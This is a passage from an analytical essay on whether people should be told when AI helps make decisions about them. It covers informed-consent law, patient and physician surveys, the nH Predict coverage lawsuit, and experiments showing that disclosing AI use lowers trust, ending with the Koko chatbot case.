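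The rule also works only if someone can tell when AI has become a "meaningful participant". A physician who saw the AI's answer first may be unable to judge this in an individual case. Hospitals could classify each system in advance, but some systems would be hard to classify. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, the software's scores determined how many radiologists read each scan.

### Textbooks, ECG readers and the plumber's tools

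Doctors have long used tools that affect treatment but that they do not usually discuss with patients. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) lists programs that interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), risk classifiers that follow fixed rules, and summaries from the medical reference service UpToDate. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, a physician's newsletter, adds drug-interaction alerts and asks whether doctors should start disclosing such tools merely because they now include AI.

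This history matters most in states that judge doctors by professional custom. It proves little under the patient-based test, because patients might have wanted to hear about ECG readers too. The D.C. Circuit also warned that an apparent custom of silence may not be a custom, since doctors may never have considered the question.

A textbook describes patients in general and leaves the physician to apply it to her patient, while the AI in Cohen's example used the patient's own records to recommend what he should do. That difference seems relevant to consent, but ECG readers complicate it because they also interpret an individual patient's data. A doctor who doubts an ECG reading can look at the trace, whereas one who doubts a recommendation drawn from dozens of items in a health record may have nothing comparable to check. A better dividing line may therefore be how far the doctor can verify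 the output and how often she does.

A Pennsylvania court held that obstetricians need no special consent to use forceps during a delivery, because forceps are a tool for carrying out a plan the patient has already accepted. Cohen asks whether the same reasoning covers AI. It might cover AI that guides a surgeon's instruments, but it is harder to apply to a system that helped choose the plan, because that system did its work before the patient agreed to anything.

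Real patients have also compared AI to a tool. In Belgium, Koshmanova and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 16 men who had prostate cancer and interviewed 11 physicians. They asked participants to imagine an AI system that would help doctors interpret MRI scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. Many patients regarded AI as part of the physician's internal process and saw no need for disclosure in every case. One patient, who called AI the doctor's tool and compared the doctor to a plumber, said he would gain no real benefit from knowing.

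Another man in the same focus group disagreed. He wanted patients to know about the AI so that they could say whether they trusted it and take this into account when deciding on a procedure. That is almost exactly what a court would mean by material information. Unlike a plumber's wrench, software can recommend replacing the boiler, and a customer who learned that it had done so might well want to hear more before paying.

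The physicians were divided too. Some saw disclosure as part of respecting a patient's autonomy, particularly when the AI had contributed to the decision. A urologist said doctors normally give patients the main line of reasoning and leave out discussions that might unsettle them. Several feared that telling patients about false alarms would lead to more procedures. *Canterbury* allows doctors to withhold information that would cause serious harm, but ordinary worry or confusion would not normally be enough.

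These interviews show that thoughtful patients can take either view, but not how common each view is, since all the patients came from one hospital and had agreed to talk about AI. In the survey that preceded the interviews, 86 percent of the 51 patients agreed that health care institutions provide the best quality of care. People who trust hospitals less might be less willing to let their doctor choose the tools.

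Changing the legal standard would be one way to avoid arguing about tools. Cohen discusses Howard Brody's 1989 proposal that a doctor obtains proper consent by thinking aloud in language the patient understands. A doctor who relied on AI would have to say so because it was part of her reasoning. For the same reason, she would have to mention any colleague she consulted or article she read. Brody's standard would require disclosure of AI, but only as part of a broader duty that doctors routinely fail to meet today.

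### What the American public wants to know

A national survey gives a better idea of how many people want disclosure. The Pew Research Center questioned 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 72 percent thought it extremely or very important for health care providers to tell them about AI in their care. Only 7 percent thought it was of little or no importance. Pew also asked about six particular tasks:

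| Task for which a provider uses AI | Should tell the patient | Need not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want disclosure for the first three tasks, but a majority of every group surveyed considered disclosure highly important in general. Support was even stronger in a smaller study at a single medical centre. Briody, Singh and colleagues report in *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology* that 96 percent of those who answered a questionnaire wanted to know if AI interpreted their images. Because the questionnaire was voluntary, respondents may have been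 more interested in the subject than other patients.

In the Pew survey, 16 percent of people said that a provider had used AI in their care, 37 percent said that none had, and 46 percent were not sure. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to say yes than those with no education beyond high school (25 percent compared with 11), but both groups were about equally likely to be unsure. Among those who said yes, only 22 percent felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used AI.

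Physicians report much more AI use. The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels this figure "any awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, it combines the 72 percent who used at least one of 17 listed applications with the 9 percent who were unsure which of them their practice offered.

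The distinction also affects the reported growth. The AMA compares 81 percent with 38 percent in 2023, when physicians could not answer that they were unsure. Counting only definite users, the share rose from 38 to 72 percent, still a large increase but a little short of double. Part of the rise may also be due to the list of applications, which was lengthened in 2026 and previously had 15 entries.

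Pew's 16 percent is a share of patients, while the AMA's 72 percent is a share of physicians, and a physician who uses AI may not use it for every patient. The 56-point difference therefore doesn't show that doctors are hiding AI from 56 percent of patients. Physicians most commonly used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care (39 percent), and only 17 percent used it to assist with diagnosis. As Ashoo points out, a patient might not regard a literature search as AI in their own care.

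The surveys suggest that patients cannot be expected to know about AI already, so the D.C. Circuit's exception for dangers that everyone knows about is unlikely to excuse not telling them now. That could change if AI becomes as familiar as blood tests. Cohen notes that this is partly circular, because people will learn how common AI is partly through whatever disclosures the law requires.

### Wanting to know and needing to know

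Rodriguez could cite the Pew results as evidence of what reasonable patients find significant, since the wish to know about AI in diagnosis is hard to call eccentric when 81 percent share it. The D.C. Circuit held that a jury does not need medical experts to decide whether a risk is material, so the views of ordinary people are relevant.

But Pew did not ask whether knowing about the AI would matter to a decision about treatment. More than half of the respondents wanted to be told about AI that schedules appointments, which has little bearing on whether to have prostate surgery. People may want to know because they are curious, care about their privacy or think honest professionals are open about using AI. These can be good reasons to tell them, but they don't make the information material under *Canterbury*.

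Cohen proposes an experiment that would come closer to the legal question. Researchers would describe a treatment recommendation to two groups, mention the AI to only one, and compare how many people accept. He guesses that patients will care a great deal when the decision is important and the AI's view was decisive. But the experiment would be a demanding test of materiality, because it would count the AI's role only if mentioning it changed people's decisions. Under *Canterbury*, information is material if a reasonable person would attach significance to it when deciding. Only a patient who sues must also show that a prudent person would have decided differently. Someone might give the AI's role serious thought and still choose the surgery, in which case it was material but its omission caused no harm.

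Surveys and experiments alone can't settle whether informed consent requires disclosing AI, because "reasonable" is partly a moral standard. In 2020 Cohen compared AI disclosure to special consent rules for abortion, which legislators have often adopted to discourage women from having abortions. Singling out one fact for a warning suggests to patients that there is something to fear. Even if a large majority of patients are wary of AI, a court would still have to decide whether their wariness is a reasonable concern or a misunderstanding.

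In Cohen's example, a moderate position seems the most defensible. If the physician already favoured surgery and the AI agreed, the patient has little need to know about it. He has good reason to want to know if the AI changed her mind from surveillance to surgery, or if she overruled its recommendation of surveillance, because both options are medically acceptable and the choice depends partly on how confident he is in the advice. Current law might not give him a remedy in any of these situations.

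### Consent when there is no option without AI

Patients want a choice as well as information. In the Pew survey, 63 percent wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21 percent were comfortable with the say they had. Just over half thought they had little or no say. Most people in the study by Briody and colleagues wanted to give consent for AI to interpret their images, 53 percent in writing and 34 percent verbally. Rodriguez's rule gives patients no veto, so it would not satisfy these people.

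An opt-out is easiest to offer while the older method is still running, as it was in the Swedish mammography trial. In 2020 Cohen doubted that medicine would soon reach the point where no reasonable doctor would work without AI. Individual hospitals may reach that point much earlier. Ashoo cites federal figures showing that 71 percent of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024. A patient cannot easily ask a hospital to switch off part of its record system for one person.

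Cohen thinks that losing the option of care without AI doesn't violate informed consent, as long as AI really improves care. Medicine abandons inferior tests all the time, and patients have no right to insist on the old ones. The condition that AI improves care is important, and Cohen cites three other scholars, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, who fear that malpractice law will push doctors to rely on AI once it outperforms them. The systems would then learn mainly from treatments that AI had recommended, and their mistakes would become harder to find. Individual patients could do little about this by refusing AI, since no other care would be available.

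Much of this difficulty comes from treating consent to an operation and consent to the software that helped recommend it as the same thing. The prostate patient needs a free choice between surgery and surveillance, and he keeps that choice even if every urologist in the country uses AI. He would have no way to refuse the AI itself, but consent law has never given patients control over how their doctors think.

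Disclosure can still be useful to someone who cannot opt out. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* discusses a framework by Mello and colleagues in which patients may change their behaviour in response to a notice. For example, a woman who knows that AI wrote a nursing summary about her mother may check it for errors and alert the next nurse. The prostate patient could ask how the system performs for men with tumours like his, or get a second opinion from a urologist who has not seen its recommendation. He could then choose between surgery and surveillance with a better idea of how much to trust the advice.

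## Does accountability require telling people?

Accountability, unlike informed consent, matters after a decision, when someone believes it was wrong and wants the organisation to explain it, correct it or pay for the harm. A borrower who was refused a loan may want this as much as a patient does. Supporters of disclosure argue that people who don't know about an AI system cannot hold anyone to account for its mistakes.

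### What a person needs to know to contest a decision

To contest a decision, a person has to know that it was made, who made it and what they based it on. AI can make each of these harder to find out.

A rejected loan applicant at least learns from the refusal letter that the lender has decided, but other decisions leave the affected person nothing to see. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) gives an example from job advertising. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook, contending that one of its tools let employers show certain job adverts only to men. The people affected were often hard to identify because, as their lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

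People who are wrong about who or what contributed to a decision may ask the wrong questions. A patient who thinks a radiologist alone missed her tumour will ask whether the radiologist was careless. If she knew that software had given her scan a low score, she might also ask how the hospital tested the software and who chose the cut-off.

A borrower who does not know that an AI helped decide her application cannot ask whether it erred or request a record of its output. She also cannot notice a pattern, because a single bad refusal looks like one loan officer's mistake. If fifty refused borrowers knew that the same model had scored them, they could compare their cases and might find that it misread income from self-employment.

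In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual legal right modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that a government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away something important. They wanted this right to supplement American proposals at the time, which relied mostly on overseeing whole systems, often before anyone used them.

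They compare existing dispute procedures in two respects: whether the law sets precise rules or general standards, and whether it prescribes only a procedure or also gives people a substantive right. American law on credit card disputes, for instance, defines a billing error and sets deadlines for investigating one. The EU's data protection law lets people contest some solely automated decisions but says little about how. (The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation of some decisions that humans make with AI.)

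Credit card disputes work partly because cardholders receive a statement that lists every charge. People affected by an AI-assisted decision have no equivalent unless someone tells them that AI was involved, so a right to contest the AI's part in the decision would be of little use on its own.

People can contest many decisions without knowing that AI was involved. US lenders must already give reasons for refusing credit, and an applicant whose recorded income is wrong can have it corrected whether a person or a model used the figure. Disclosure helps most when the fault lies in the system rather than in the facts of one case. It also helps on appeal, because the person can ask whether the new reviewer has seen the same AI output, which would make the review less independent than it appears.

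### The moral crumple zone

People who don't know about the AI will usually blame the human they dealt with. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

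One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control panel light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

Human intermediaries are exposed to blame because they are the only part of the chain that the affected person sees. The Belgian physicians, for example, expected to answer for systems they had not designed. But some professionals do have real control. A radiologist who had the images and enough time to look at them, but approved the AI's reading without doing so, deserves at least part of the blame.

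Disclosure could correct misplaced blame by letting the patient know that the developer who built the AI system and the hospital that chose it may share responsibility. But a professional could also use disclosure as an excuse. A patient who hears "the system recommended it" may think there is nothing more to ask, especially if nobody at the hospital can explain the recommendation.

Telling the patient about the AI does not change who is legally responsible. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) examines responsibility under English law, which compares a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably competent doctor. Berz argues that the clinician should remain legally accountable for decisions involving AI, but that those who design, approve and endorse the systems should carry more of the burden of justifying them. If courts took this view, a doctor could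 not avoid a negligence claim merely by having mentioned the AI, and the hospital would also have to explain why it had told its doctors to trust the AI.

The risk of shifting blame therefore depends largely on what the notice says. "AI was used in your care" doesn't tell the patient who is responsible. If the notice names the doctor who made the decision and the hospital department responsible for the software, the patient has two places to complain. But naming the doctor as the decision-maker would be misleading if the doctor had no real freedom to disagree with the system. Patients have made an allegation of this kind against the largest health insurer in the United States.

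### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many of them get their benefits through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. In November 2023, patients and relatives sued UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm and its subsidiary naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over a program called nH Predict.

When a patient leaves hospital to recover in a skilled nursing facility, the program estimates how long they will need to stay. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it does this by comparing the person's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

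The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an article from a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

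The two sides agree on very little about what nH Predict did. UnitedHealth Group states its position in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

| Question | What the patients allege | What the company replies |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage? | nH Predict does, in place of doctors. | Only physician medical directors deny coverage, and they do not rely on nH Predict. |
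| What is the program for? | It fixes the point at which payment stops. | Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use it to plan discharge and to help schedule reviews of a stay. |
| Can staff disagree with it? | Managers set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and punished or dismissed staff who deviated. | It denies this. Coordinators use their own clinical judgement to schedule reviews, and they can approve care but not deny it. |
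| Can patients see its reports? | Staff refuse requests and call the reports proprietary. | It denies this. |
| How accurate is it? | It has a 90 percent error rate. | It denies this. |

No court has decided any of these questions. The last one also relies on the patients' doubtful belief that appeals reverse more than 90 percent of denials. Even if that is right, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure does not show that 90 percent of all denials were wrong.

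The patients also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Their source is a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of these denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. Nobody appealed the remaining 2.8 million or so. These figures cover every kind of care, so they are only a rough guide to decisions that end a nursing stay.

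The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 report from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer began using naviHealth's reviewers and its software at the same time, in July of that year, so either could have caused the increase. One way to separate their effects would be to look at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth also manages care but, according to the company, does not use nH Predict. The court refused the patients' request for documents about those facilities because they had not shown that the documents were relevant to their claims.

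### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts survived. Both depend on the insurer's plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court must decide whether the insurer kept to that statement.

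In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company wanted from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers oversight by the company's AI Review Board, government investigations, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data and rules. The court expressly left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

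In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to amend its answer and extended the deadline for the patients' expert evidence to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company wanted to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The patients had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company was more than a year late. In its amended answer, filed three days after the ruling, the company points out that the court has not certified the case as a class action, so the patients cannot yet represent everyone whose coverage ended in this way.

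### What the case says about disclosure

The surviving claims are about a promise the insurer allegedly broke and do not depend on any general duty to tell members about AI. If the plan documents had said that staff would use a prediction program when reviewing a stay, members would have known more but might have had a weaker contract claim. An insurer could therefore disclose its use of AI in broad terms mainly to protect itself.

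The case also shows that saying "a physician decided" may reveal little about the program's influence. Even if the company's account is entirely correct, nH Predict helps determine when a coordinator reviews a stay, and at that review the case can go to a physician who may end coverage. A patient whom the program expects to recover quickly may face that review sooner. The program can therefore influence the date on which coverage ends even if the physician never sees the prediction.

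The company confirms that Lokken's representatives appealed, which they could do without knowing what the program had predicted. Such an appeal depends on whether the patient still meets Medicare's conditions, such as needing skilled care every day, so evidence about the patient's health is usually more useful than evidence about software. The appeals failed to restore his coverage. A family in that position might have wanted to know whether a prediction about similar patients had set the timing of the review, but knowing that alone would not have proved that he still qualified.

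Members also have to decide whether to appeal before they get the full reasons. When coverage of a nursing stay ends, they receive a standard notice, and UnitedHealth Group says they get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. But the argument for contestation depends on people learning the basis for a decision before they choose whether to dispute it. Even the detailed explanation might not mention nH Predict, since the company maintains that the program plays no part in denials.

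The wider public learned of the alleged practice from the press. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* notes that the lawsuit followed an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported on internal documents about the 1 percent target. An appeal concerning one patient would have been unlikely to reveal a target that concerned thousands.

### The case for relying on responsibility and oversight

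Opponents of individual notices reasonably reply that the professional and the organisation answer for the result, whatever tools they used. A patient whose doctor negligently missed a tumour can sue without knowing whether the doctor relied on software, a textbook or memory. The hospital and the developer can argue between themselves about who should pay if software misled the doctor. On this view, accountability needs a clear rule about who is responsible and competent people to inspect the systems, and notifying every patient would add little.

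The reply works best when harm is obvious and the law does not require the injured person to explain it. Negligence law usually requires that explanation. As Berz points out, the claimant must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm, but the doctor and hospital hold most of the information. Berz argues that courts can reduce this imbalance by drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing records would have counted against the party that should have kept or disclosed them. A hospital would then gain nothing by failing to save its AI output.

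This protection doesn't depend on a notice at the time of treatment, because a careful lawyer could ask about AI in every case, just as lawyers ask for medical records. But somebody has to consult a lawyer first, and a patient who blames bad luck for a bad outcome may never do so.

Audits can begin without any complaint. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose examining a system's error profile, which covers how often it errs, in which direction and for which groups. They treat organisations that make important decisions as agents of the public, with interests that can differ from those of the people they serve. For example, an insurer that saves money on every denial has more reason to correct wrongful approvals than wrongful denials. If the errors favoured the organisation in this way, or were much more common for one group, Cofone and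 Strandburg would presume that the organisation must disclose more unless it could justify the pattern.

Cofone and Strandburg expect organisations to object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people to game the system. Publishing error rates is unlikely to do either, so an organisation can do it early and with little harm to itself. They also distinguish the public, which needs to know how well a system works, from the affected person, who needs to know what it did in their own case. A published error rate could lead a regulator to investigate a lender, but a borrower would not learn from it that the model had scored her.

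### Which substitutes depend on a complaint

An audit can only count errors that come to light, and fields differ greatly in how this happens. In the Swedish mammography trial, researchers could count the cancers that appeared between screenings without waiting for anyone to complain. Lenders do not usually learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. One way to find out is to lend to a few applicants whom the model rejected.

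For insurers, a successful appeal is the most visible sign of a wrong denial. If people appeal less because they don't know how the insurer reached its decision, an audit based on appeals will find fewer errors, and the system will look more accurate than it is. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

Logs have the advantage that an organisation can keep them whether or not anyone knows about them, though somebody still has to read them. A regulator with the power to inspect logs can do so on its own initiative, but the patients in Minnesota needed a lawsuit and a court order to get documents about nH Predict.

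Regulators and legislators can look for patterns that no patient could see, as the Senate investigators did. Aviation investigators examine accidents without waiting for a passenger to complain. This kind of oversight depends on money, legal powers and sometimes political interest, but not on what the affected person knew. Courts and appeal bodies, however, mostly wait for someone to bring a case.

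Employees and journalists sometimes reveal what the people affected were not told. Katyal recommends codes of conduct, impact statements and stronger protection for whistleblowers, partly because many companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Employees are well placed to know about practices such as a target for following predictions. But a company may not have an employee willing to risk speaking out, and Katyal concedes that she relies on private companies because legislators are reluctant to act.

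Several of these substitutes could therefore find a faulty system more reliably than millions of notices could, but they are weaker at helping the individual. If an auditor finds that a model wrongly refused one applicant in twenty, those applicants get nothing unless somebody identifies them. A regulator could order the lender to find them, reopen their files and offer them loans, in which case they would not have needed a notice. Without such an order, a person who knew about the AI and kept the decision letter would be much better placed to come forward.

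Speed also matters, because a borrower may be able to wait for a corrected decision, but a patient leaving a nursing facility often cannot. Lokken had died by the time the Senate report describing the rise in denials appeared, more than two years after he broke his leg.

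## What disclosure does to trust in the professional

In most experiments, people trusted a professional less after learning that he or she had used AI. This contradicts a common defence of disclosure, that openness builds trust. The size of the drop, called the trust penalty, depends on the task, what the AI did and what people believed beforehand. Even a large penalty would not settle whether the professional should have disclosed the use of AI.

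### Thirteen experiments

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, hiring managers and investors. Participants judged people and organisations that either disclosed using AI or did not mention it. The work ranged from writing messages to analysis and art. Trust was lower after disclosure every time. A university press release, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors' trust in firms fell by 18 percent when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent after disclosure.

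Schilke and Reimann tried to avoid the penalty with softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance with a detection tool, and fell less when users disclosed it themselves. In an article for The Conversation, republished by the University of Arizona as *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the two researchers conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

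Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure lowers trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Staying silent then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. A teacher whose students run everything through a detector might face a chance that high. A radiologist's patients never see the software and have no detector to run, so a radiologist who cared only about keeping their trust would usually have little reason to tell them.

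### Why trust falls

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty by a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for the role. Their 2026 paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three perceptions: whether the person is doing the job in a normal way (typicality), whether they are putting in effort and care (commitment), and whether the work reflects their own judgement (authenticity).

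The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who says she has started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 thought something about this was socially inappropriate and explained why in writing. They described her as "taking the easy route" or worried that she would miss good candidates. The answers fitted the three categories neatly, but the wording of the questions encouraged this. One question defined a type of legitimacy as being seen as "common practice", and several people replied that using ChatGPT was not common practice. ChatGPT did the main coding of the answers, and the researchers then checked its coding.

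In a separate experiment on trust, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice from the managing director dismissing a colleague. One group saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. This is a moderate difference (Cohen's d = 0.46), though the sample was too small to estimate it precisely. A replication found the same pattern.

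People who knew about the ChatGPT use also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic. The data fit a sequence in which people first see AI use as unusual and therefore doubt the person's effort and sincerity. Schilke and Reimann caution that they measured these perceptions but did not manipulate them, so the order remains unproven. If the order is right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, because disclosed use would no longer seem unusual.

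A dismissal notice is also unusually personal. Someone losing a job may feel entitled to a few minutes of the director's own time, however well the notice is written. A patient having a scan probably cares more about whether the radiologist finds the tumour than about how much of their own time the radiologist spends.

### Advertisements for doctors

Two studies tested the penalty in medicine with advertisements for fictitious family doctors. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed them to 1,276 US adults in four randomly assigned groups. The advertisements were alike except that one did not mention AI, while the others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor on a five-point scale:

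| Average rating | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating by a statistically significant amount, though the effects were fairly small (Cohen's d between 0.16 and 0.41). Ratings did not differ significantly among the three kinds of AI use. Trustworthiness ratings fell nearly as much for a doctor who used AI for paperwork as for one who used it to decide on treatments, so people may have been reacting more to the mention of AI than to how the doctor used it.

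The later study, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), made a different comparison. It recruited 1,200 Americans in November 2025 and analysed answers from the 1,030 who passed three checks on whether they had noticed the key details. Each person saw three advertisements for doctors. Some people saw only doctors who used AI for diagnostics and therapy, and the others saw only doctors who never used it.

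Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors, recommend them or follow their treatment plans, and more likely to want a second opinion. They would not travel as far, pay as much or wait as long to see them. These effects were again modest, and the doctor's age, gender and race did not significantly change them.

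The participants' own age seemed to matter more. On nearly every measure, the penalty was larger among people under 45. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming, but it counts against the expectation that the penalty will disappear as a generation used to AI grows up. The researchers suggest that younger people may know more about the technology's limits.

Comparing a doctor who uses AI with one who never does can make the cost of disclosure look larger than it is. Most doctors today say nothing about AI, and saying nothing is different from promising not to use it. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, tested both. In June 2024, they asked 1,762 Americans to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to seek this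 doctor's help averaged:

- 0.63 when the doctor did not use AI at all
- 0.50 when the description did not mention AI
- 0.34 when the doctor used AI moderately
- 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively.

The gap between no use and moderate use is 0.29, but 0.13 of that comes from promising to avoid AI. A doctor who currently says nothing would lose 0.16 by disclosing moderate use. This is still a larger drop than in the first advertising study, where willingness to make an appointment fell by between 0.07 and 0.12 on the same scale. One reason may be that Chen and Cui gave ChatGPT as an example of the AI. Participants may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a public chatbot, which would worry many people who have no objection to a tested medical product.

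The penalty in this study was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties, which makes the age difference in the later advertising study less certain. The penalty was smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

### Messages that an AI drafted

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) let people read AI's work rather than only telling them about AI, as an advertisement does. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed members of a volunteer patient committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded. Each respondent received three imaginary exchanges with a clinician, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer.

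Doctors wrote some of the replies. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote the others, which doctors checked and changed minimally. The researchers then told respondents that the clinician had written the reply or that AI had, or they didn't mention an author. They assigned these labels independently of who had written the text, so some were false. This let them measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the writing.

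Respondents preferred the AI's writing. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. But an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The seriousness of the topic did not significantly affect these drops.

The gain from the AI's writing was therefore about three times as large as the loss from disclosing it. Since the researchers found no sign that the two effects depended on each other, a draft labelled as AI-written should score about 0.2 points higher than a doctor's own unlabelled message. Most people were satisfied whichever version they saw, with 78 percent satisfied under the AI label, 81 percent under no label and 82 percent under the human label.

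Labeling a message as human-written had much the same effect as leaving it unlabeled, which Cavalier and colleagues take as a possible sign that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that sends unlabeled AI drafts leaves patients falsely believing that a person wrote them, even though it has said nothing untrue. People's assumptions may have changed since 2023, and the respondents were older and better educated than the committee members who did not reply.

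### The Koko case

The best-known story about AI-drafted messages comes from Koko, a nonprofit whose free online service lets people describe a problem and receive support from strangers. In October 2022, its cofounder Rob Morris let the helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to draft their replies. They could send, edit or reject each draft.

Morris announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. He wrote that Koko had provided mental health support to about 4,000 people, with helpers using AI on about 30,000 messages. He said recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and response times halved to well under a minute. But Koko had soon withdrawn the feature. Morris wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ..." and that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

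Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI from people in distress, and that those people felt let down when they found out. But Morris then said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that the "people" who learned about the machine were himself and his team, who had come to recognise its formulaic style. He told Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that recipients had known all along, because Koko explained the bot when they signed up and labelled each message. New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include his clarification.

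How much the recipients understood is harder to establish. According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), a copy of an NBC News report, the notification read "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)", which left unclear whether the bot had made a minor edit or written the whole reply. Vice noted that on the chat platform Discord, Koko promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that Morris called the feature "opt-in", but recipients could avoid it only by not reading the message. No ethics board had reviewed the test. Morris argued that it would have been exempt from the usual consent rules, and later said that Koko was looking into outside review.

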